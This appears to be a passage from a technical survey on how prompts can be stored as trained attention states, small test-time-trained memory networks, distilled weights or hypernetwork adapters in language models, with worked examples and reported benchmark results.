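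A trained initial state is less constrained than one produced by a prompt. A three-token prompt leaves a matrix of rank at most three in each head, and its keys and values in the upper layers depend on the lower layers' outputs for the same three tokens. Training can set every entry of every head's matrix separately, so it may produce a set of states that no text could, which makes the result a poor guide to how the model represents text.

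Forget gates make such a state fade as the model reads, as they do with a saved prompt. Adding a trained matrix at every step avoids the fading, but the matrix then no longer corresponds to something the model read at the beginning.

### Memories that are small networks

The feature map in PrefixMemory-Tuning can also be trained. With φ(q) = ReLU(Wq + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the added term φ(q)ᵀM is a small feed-forward network applied to the query. This is close to Chen and colleagues' suggestion to approximate the key-value matrix with networks. In a softmax head, a prompt's effect consists of two non-linear functions of the query, and a network could in principle approximate both more closely than a matrix with a fixed feature map.

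The first results are mixed. On the date questions, the network scored 64.5% with LLaMA2, against 71.2% for the standard version, and 77.1% with Qwen2.5, against 76.6%. On the encyclopedia categories, it did better with LLaMA2 (95.0% against 92.7%) and worse with Qwen2.5 (95.0% against 96.9%). On emotions, it did slightly worse with both. It was 1.5 points behind on average over the six comparisons. Exchanging the fixed function in φ for a similar one raised the average by 0.6 points, so differences of this size are weak evidence about the value of a network. With so few training examples, extra parameters could easily do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues left how to initialise the network and keep its training stable for later work.

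In these experiments, the network stays the same while the model reads. A more radical design makes the network itself the memory, and changes its weights with every token. The starting point is the delta rule's gradient step on the error ½‖Sᵀk − v‖². Replacing the matrix with a network f that has weights W gives

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ ½‖f(kₜ; Wₜ₋₁) − vₜ‖²

oₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

where η is the step size and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights. The head writes by training the network to return the value when it receives the key, and reads by giving it the query. If f is linear, this is the delta rule again. Two kinds of training therefore take place at different times. Ordinary training, before the model is used, sets the projections that produce keys, values and queries, along with the starting weights W₀. The small network then continues to learn from each text and starts again from W₀ with the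 next.

A network can store associations that a matrix cannot. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both return 1, and the key (1, 1) should return 0. A matrix that gets the first two right must return 2 for the third, because its readout for a sum of keys is the sum of the readouts. A network with two hidden units can compute

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

for the key (a, b), which is right in all three cases. A fixed feature map could also solve this example, but the network can adapt its features to the text. It usually has a larger state as well. For 64-component keys and values, a two-layer network with 256 hidden units has about 33,000 weights, eight times as many entries as the matrix. Some of its advantage may come from size alone.

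Test-time training layers, introduced in 2024, work in this way, with either a linear model or a two-layer network as the memory. In tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, both versions kept predicting better as the context grew, while the recurrent model Mamba stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. The network version was slowed by moving its weights in and out of the processor's memory. Titans, which Google researchers published soon afterwards, uses a deeper network. It adds a forget gate and gives the updates momentum, so that a surprising token also affects what the memory learns from the next few. Its designers reported that it could find facts hidden in texts of more than two million tokens.

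A later approach, from late 2025, trains some of the transformer's own feed-forward layers to predict the next token as the model reads. At 3 billion parameters, its predictions improved with context length in the same way as those of full softmax attention. It was still far worse than full attention at retrieving an isolated detail from a long text, so replacing the matrix with a network does not remove the basic difficulty of a fixed-size memory.

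Interpretability work is harder with a network than with a matrix. One can still convert a prompt exactly by saving the weights it produces. But the tokens' contributions are no longer additive, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier tokens produced, and the readout is not linear in what the model has written. For example, Young's formula for predicting the effect of an edit multiplies one match on the key side by one match on the value side, and a two-layer memory has no such simple product.

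### Moving a prompt into ordinary weights

*Context distillation* also puts a prompt into a model's existing weights, by training the model without the prompt to give the same outputs as the model with it. Chen and colleagues trace the method to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021 and by two other groups in 2022, but object that it takes a lot of computation and has no theoretical guarantees. Training a cartridge follows the same principle but stores the result in a small KV cache and leaves the weights unchanged.

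Distillation is approximate, and more training cannot always make it exact. In plain linear attention, for example, new key and value projections can never reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. Distillation can still work well on the inputs that matter in practice, especially if it also changes the feed-forward layers.

Training separately for every prompt is slow. Some researchers therefore train a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a prompt and produces an *adapter* in a single pass. The adapter is usually a low-rank change to the weights, as in LoRA. Most of the computation then happens earlier, when the hypernetwork is trained, but the adapter has the same limitation as a distilled one, since it has to be fixed before the input arrives.

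Benoit Dherin and colleagues avoided this obstacle in 2025 by letting the change depend on the input. Theirs is the token-by-token change to feed-forward weights that Goldwaser and colleagues extended to current architectures. The running example shows why one change does not serve for all tokens. Without the prompt, the head passes (1, 1) to the feed-forward part. With it, the query (1, 0) yields (3, 1). If the feed-forward weight matrix W is the identity, the required change is

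ΔW = (2, 0)ᵀ(1, 1) / 2 = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

and the new matrix indeed turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). Now take a token with the same key and value but the query (0, 1). Without the prompt, the head again passes on (1, 1), but with the prompt it passes on (1, 4). No fixed matrix can turn the same vector into both (3, 1) and (1, 4).

The context bias handles both tokens because it acts where the head's query is still available. In a full transformer, the residual stream also carries each token's own vector, so the feed-forward part would usually receive different inputs for the two tokens. A fixed change to the feed-forward weights could therefore give different results for each token, but the changed weights would have to compute from those vectors what the head would have retrieved.
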